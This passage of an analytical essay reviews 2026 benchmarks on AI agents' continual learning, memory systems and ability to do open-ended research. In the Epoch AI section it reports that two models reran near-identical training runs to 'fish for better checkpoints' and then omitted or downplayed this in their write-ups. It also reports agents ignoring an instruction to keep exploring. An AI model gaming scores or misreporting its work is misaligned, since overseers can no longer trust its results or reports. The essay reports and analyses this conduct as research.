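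In the shop, revising the payment code until the tests pass is like an EdgeBench task. Writing a refund feature that accounts for the bank's false reports, months after the engineer explained them, is more like playing a new game. It is harder than a new game, though, because the model was given the explanation during a different task.

### Carrying lessons to the next task

Asawa and colleagues test whether a model can build up expertise by giving it sequences of related problems in six fields. Their benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, the test of context learning by Dou and colleagues. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column for verified purchases is called `vrf`, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the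 share of these it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The same system also attempts each problem without any memory of the others. Its normalised gain is

*g* = (*r*ₘₑₘ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

where *r*ₘₑₘ is its average reward with memory, *r*₀ its average without, and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible. If memory raises the average from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%, or a quarter of the possible improvement.

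| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | | | 23.9% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | | | |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, and for the notepad with two of the three models. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better with the notepad than with the full history. With GPT-5.4, ACE also cost over three times as much as the full history. Mem0 had a lower total reward than the full history (15.1% compared with 20.1%), but its gain was as large. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, which range from about 3 to 9 points.

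The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has somewhat different figures. With GPT-5.4, it lists gains of 22.4% for Mem0, 18.9% for the full history and 15.6% for the notepad, which is double the earlier figure for the notepad. The full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has the highest reward.

The sequences also favor the full history because they have only 12 to 120 problems, which makes the record short compared with a project's archive. After years of work, the record would have to be shortened, and these results give little evidence about the best way to do that.

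Memory did harm as well as good, because systems generalised too quickly from a few cases and often kept early mistakes even when feedback showed they were wrong. Asawa and colleagues also compared gains right after the environment changed, when a system had only older lessons to rely on, with gains after it had received new feedback. Sonnet with a notepad carried older lessons over best but adapted more slowly. GPT-5.4 with the full history gained almost nothing from older lessons after a change.

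The sequence most like a software project is a set of 19 GitHub issues in one codebase, where an agent earns more reward for using fewer steps. Even the top-ranked system gained almost nothing from memory on these issues. An agent can search a repository quickly, so remembering where things are may save few steps. The reward also doesn't measure whether an agent has learned what the maintainers want, which is where experience might help most.

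### When earlier work is relevant

Memory can only help if earlier tasks contain something that later ones need. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) control this by building some task sequences in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the other sequences, which they call naive, the tasks may be unrelated.

Good memory designs barely outperformed bad ones in the naive sequences, but the difference was clearer in the controlled sequences. Memory often brought little benefit in naive sequences or on tasks held back for testing, and sometimes made results worse. A benchmark made up of unrelated tasks could therefore make a useful memory system look worthless. But real projects contain many unrelated tasks, so the system also has to recognise when a lesson doesn't apply.

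*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reduced this kind of harm in code repair by sorting lessons by task type and retrieving only those that match the current task. With the same lessons stored, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons using Qwen3-Coder-Next, the method scored 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than adding no new lessons, which means the shared memory was slightly worse than adding none.

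In the shop, a system that sorts by task type might file the bank's false reports under "payment code" and then fail to retrieve them for a refund feature. A shared memory would be more likely to retrieve them for that feature, but also more likely to retrieve them when someone is changing the website's fonts.

*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much it helped varied widely by model and field.

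### A test based on professional work

The broadest of these benchmarks, *Continual Learning Exam*, appeared in October 2026. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task is a series of five assignments for the same role, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Later assignments draw on tools, data, preferences and conventions from earlier ones.

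The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of the assignments. These figures include a second attempt with feedback after each failure, which added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback. No group had a second attempt without feedback, so the two effects can't be separated.

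The benchmark's developers see the scores as evidence that continual learning is hard for current agents. But the ladder format lowers scores even if learning is not the problem. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of all assignments, nearly the same as Opus 5. Opus 5's scores are therefore consistent with a constant chance of passing, but also with learning a lot while the assignments get harder. Running the later assignments with and without the memory of earlier ones would help distinguish between these two explanations.

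All the systems in this exam had fixed weights, as did those that Asawa and colleagues tested. Shu and colleagues compared only memory stored outside the model. None of these benchmarks compared notes with weight updates on the same sequence of tasks, so it remains unclear which would make a model more likely to recall the March incident when someone asks for refunds.

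## Is missing context what separates self-contained problems from open-ended projects?

A mathematical problem can have almost no hidden context. The unit distance problem, for example, is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. That sentence states the whole task, anyone can look up the earlier work, and solvers don't need an engineer to remember why the task was worded that way.

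Models did very well on such problems in 2026. By July, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, including on the unit distance problem, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems in areas such as geometry, coding theory and cryptography. An internal version of Astra had found them using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems it had been given, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model mostly received a single prompt per problem.

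Results on open-ended research are more mixed, and missing context is one possible reason. Researchers know what they have already tried and what would convince their colleagues, but they write little of this down. If this explains the difference, models should do well at research when the task description contains everything that matters, and badly when insiders know much more.

### Outsiders and insiders

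*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's work with what insiders knew. The study used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, the agent tried to find an answer and wrote a paper, which members of the original research team then reviewed.

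The first question was whether a model's *persona*, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights. The second was how to build an alarm for when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional money for computing and full access to the web. It also received a short description of the background. For the second question, the description named nine existing methods, explained why some raise false alarms, and listed four features of such models that a new method could exploit. But the researchers deliberately gave no hint of which approaches were promising. Like the contractors METR compared with maintainers, the agent started without the insiders' experience, which in this case was months of work on the same question.

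The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The authors still rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. The second paper tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of this kind could work.

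*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), by contrast, uses eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, so nobody had an insider's knowledge of them. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The tested model gets written instructions, data and internet access, and can use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

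Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with directly relevant research experience and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. So the experts knew their subject but had no history with the project. At least two of them then attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits. Any history that built up during an attempt was in written reports, which the model could reread as easily as a person could.

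The measure is a *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

with both times taken at the same score. Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker one. If a model needs 20 hours to reach what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it agreed to do, with an interval that includes parity.

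This is strong evidence against a general lack of research judgement, because much of a researcher's work is choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It is weaker evidence about how good the final results are. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months.

### When the information was there

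The evidence so far fits the missing-context explanation, since models did badly against insiders and well against newcomers. But the rejected papers also had faults that more background might not have fixed.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early approaches in them. Before the agents finished, another copy of the model and several outside AI tools reviewed the drafts and raised the authors' main objections, including that the personality traits were hand-picked. The internal reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they gave the most serious objections no more weight than minor ones.

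The agents also failed to follow instructions. Kirgis and colleagues had asked them to explore for a minimum period, because agents in trial runs had settled on an approach too early. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to a method after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never found a new direction, although it had 110 hours left. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and wrote papers over the nine-page limit. The persona paper cited 16 earlier works, compared with 52 in the original, even though the agent could search the web.

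Some of this is still a context problem. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions partly because the software kept compacting their context. But the researchers had already supplied the missing text, which was not part of the original authors' history.

Knowing which objection is fatal may also be tacit knowledge that researchers acquire over years of writing and reviewing papers. If so, a weaker version of the missing-context explanation would still hold, but giving the model more documents might not help much, just as the written instruction to keep exploring did not.

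Epoch AI came closer to testing this directly by comparing models that lacked a research idea with models that had it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which a model has to invent a new technique for *post-training*, the training that follows the initial learning from text. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

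Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own.

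GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried it but dropped it after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original. Not knowing the idea was therefore only part of the problem, and Owen and Bye conclude that models also have trouble carrying out ideas.

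Still, a paper gives only part of a project's context. It presents the finished method and usually leaves out the settings that failed and the small decisions that made the method work. Naur's second group of programmers misunderstood the compiler even though they had its full documentation. Epoch AI could test whether these details matter here by also giving the models the inventors' code, notes and failed runs.

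Fable 5 may also be a poor test of what models can do in this field. Kirgis and colleagues chose not to use it because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, they could explain some of the model's failure.

### Checking, length and selection

Mathematics differs from most research in other ways too. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a model can try many arguments and keep the one that passes. Published successes may also hide many failures, and research projects often take longer.

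A competition called First Proof helps separate these explanations. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI's internal model probably solved at least five of the ten.

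| Test | What the human experts had | Feedback during the work | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Their own solutions | No official checker | A week | At least 5 of 10 probably solved |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Months of work on the question | Reviews by AI | Six days | Both papers rejected |
| Owen and Bye | The finished method | Scores from long, noisy training runs | 3,000 processor hours | 15% of the gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
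| Jaffe and Sherburn | 4 to 16 hours of reading | A score for each submission | 40 processor hours, within five days | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |

Automatic checking clearly helps. Each of OpenAI's ten results from the summer has a version in Lean, which a computer can check. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, so it's unclear from their test whether Opus 5.5 did well because the instructions were complete or because it soon learned when an idea had failed. In Epoch AI's test, feedback was slower and noisy enough for a useless method to look good. Nobody could give the persona paper a comparable score at any stage.

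But models have also solved mathematical problems without a formal check. The First Proof problems needed expert review, and OpenAI claimed six solutions, then withdrew one. Of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released, only about 45% included computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in an argument that two of them depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. So formal checking makes results more reliable, but models can find them without it.

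A project's length explains less of the difference. The TasteVal attempts could last up to 120 hours, the same as the agents' deadline in Kirgis and colleagues' study before it was extended by a day. One difference is that a separate coding agent in TasteVal handled the code and its errors, so the model had much less to keep track of. A long project may therefore cause trouble mainly by filling the model's context.

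The apparent size of the gap between mathematics and research depends heavily on which problems are selected. In October, OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. An agent with the same chance of success on any research question would fail both of Kirgis and colleagues' questions 82% of the time. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried and failed to solve while producing its ten summer results.

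First Proof is a fairer comparison, because OpenAI ran its model on all ten problems and could not choose which results to report. It also closely resembles Kirgis and colleagues' test. In both, experts had already answered the question, and the model had about a week and could not look up the answer. A model with a 50% chance of success on each question would still fail two out of two a quarter of the time, so the authors' detailed criticisms are better evidence of a weakness in research than the two failures alone.

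Even those criticisms have limits, because the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But most of the same problems appeared when they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for testing its best idea on a larger scale.

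Some of the contrast between Opus 5.5's success and the rejected papers may also come from comparing a newer model with an older one. On TasteVal's recent trend, a model three months older than Opus 5.5 would have a multiplier of about 1.15, barely ahead of the experts.

### Vague requests and open choices

In all these tests, a person had already chosen the question. Choosing the question is a large part of research in mathematics too. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the October papers "the beginning, not the completion."

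*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) left the choice of question to a coding agent, which had a document of instructions and two sets of written procedures. The agent produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a specialist workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so the marks are only a rough guide. A sentence or two describing the research area changed the kind of work the agent did, which suggests that a little context about what researchers in a field value could help a lot.

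Access to more existing work does not necessarily lead to new ideas. The company Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had relied too much on other people's solutions, so it ran newer models without internet access. Some did much better than others at choosing and interpreting experiments, but none found a fundamentally new method.

A model given a vague prompt can still have plenty of context, so its success doesn't necessarily contradict the missing-context explanation. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. If Sol could read the company's training code and records of earlier models, it may have had far more context than an outsider with a carefully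 written brief.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's ordinary work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context, as Microsoft's diagnosis system did by asking questions. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the verdict on whether AI could replace the staff as "not yet". Repeating the tasks with the relevant context supplied would show how many of the lost points came from failing to find it.

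### What alignment researchers find missing

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is a useful case because much of its knowledge is held by a small community. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the researcher Abram Demski wrote that when a model produced bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked, but that asking for help with technical alignment research felt very different. He thought making models comparatively more useful for safety work should be a safety priority, and he wanted more systematic study of what models can and cannot help with.

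One explanation for the difference is that models lack domain knowledge, as there is little specialised writing on alignment for them to learn from. Another is a lack of checking, since a bad argument about a future AI system does not fail visibly the way a faulty program does. Demski's experience fits both explanations. Neither applies equally to the whole field, because a lot of safety research is ordinary programming and experiments.

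Models have since made progress on the parts of alignment research where someone can define a score. In one experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list, from April 2026, a team at Anthropic had agents work in parallel on *weak-to-strong* training, which means training a stronger model using only a weaker one's supervision. This is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In a limited comparison, the agents did better than the humans. The persona question, from the UK AI Security Institute, is also safety research, but it had no such score, and the agent's paper was one of the two rejected.

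Judging which safety research is worth doing remains harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed in 60% of 92 comparisons, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. At a low reasoning setting, it agreed in 48% of comparisons.

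The test measures agreement with experts rather than how the research turned out, and the experts initially disagreed a lot. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences and revise their scores, then kept the comparisons the experts felt strongly about. The results predate the newest models. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

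TASTE could be used to test the missing-context explanation with fairly little effort. In their discussions, the researchers told one another their reasons, but a model given only the proposals would have to infer them. Baig and colleagues could give models the reasons from discussions of other proposals, without revealing any verdicts on the ones being tested. If the score rose well above 60%, the models had lacked knowledge that researchers can put into words. If it hardly changed, the models either could not apply those reasons to new proposals or needed something the discussions had not captured.
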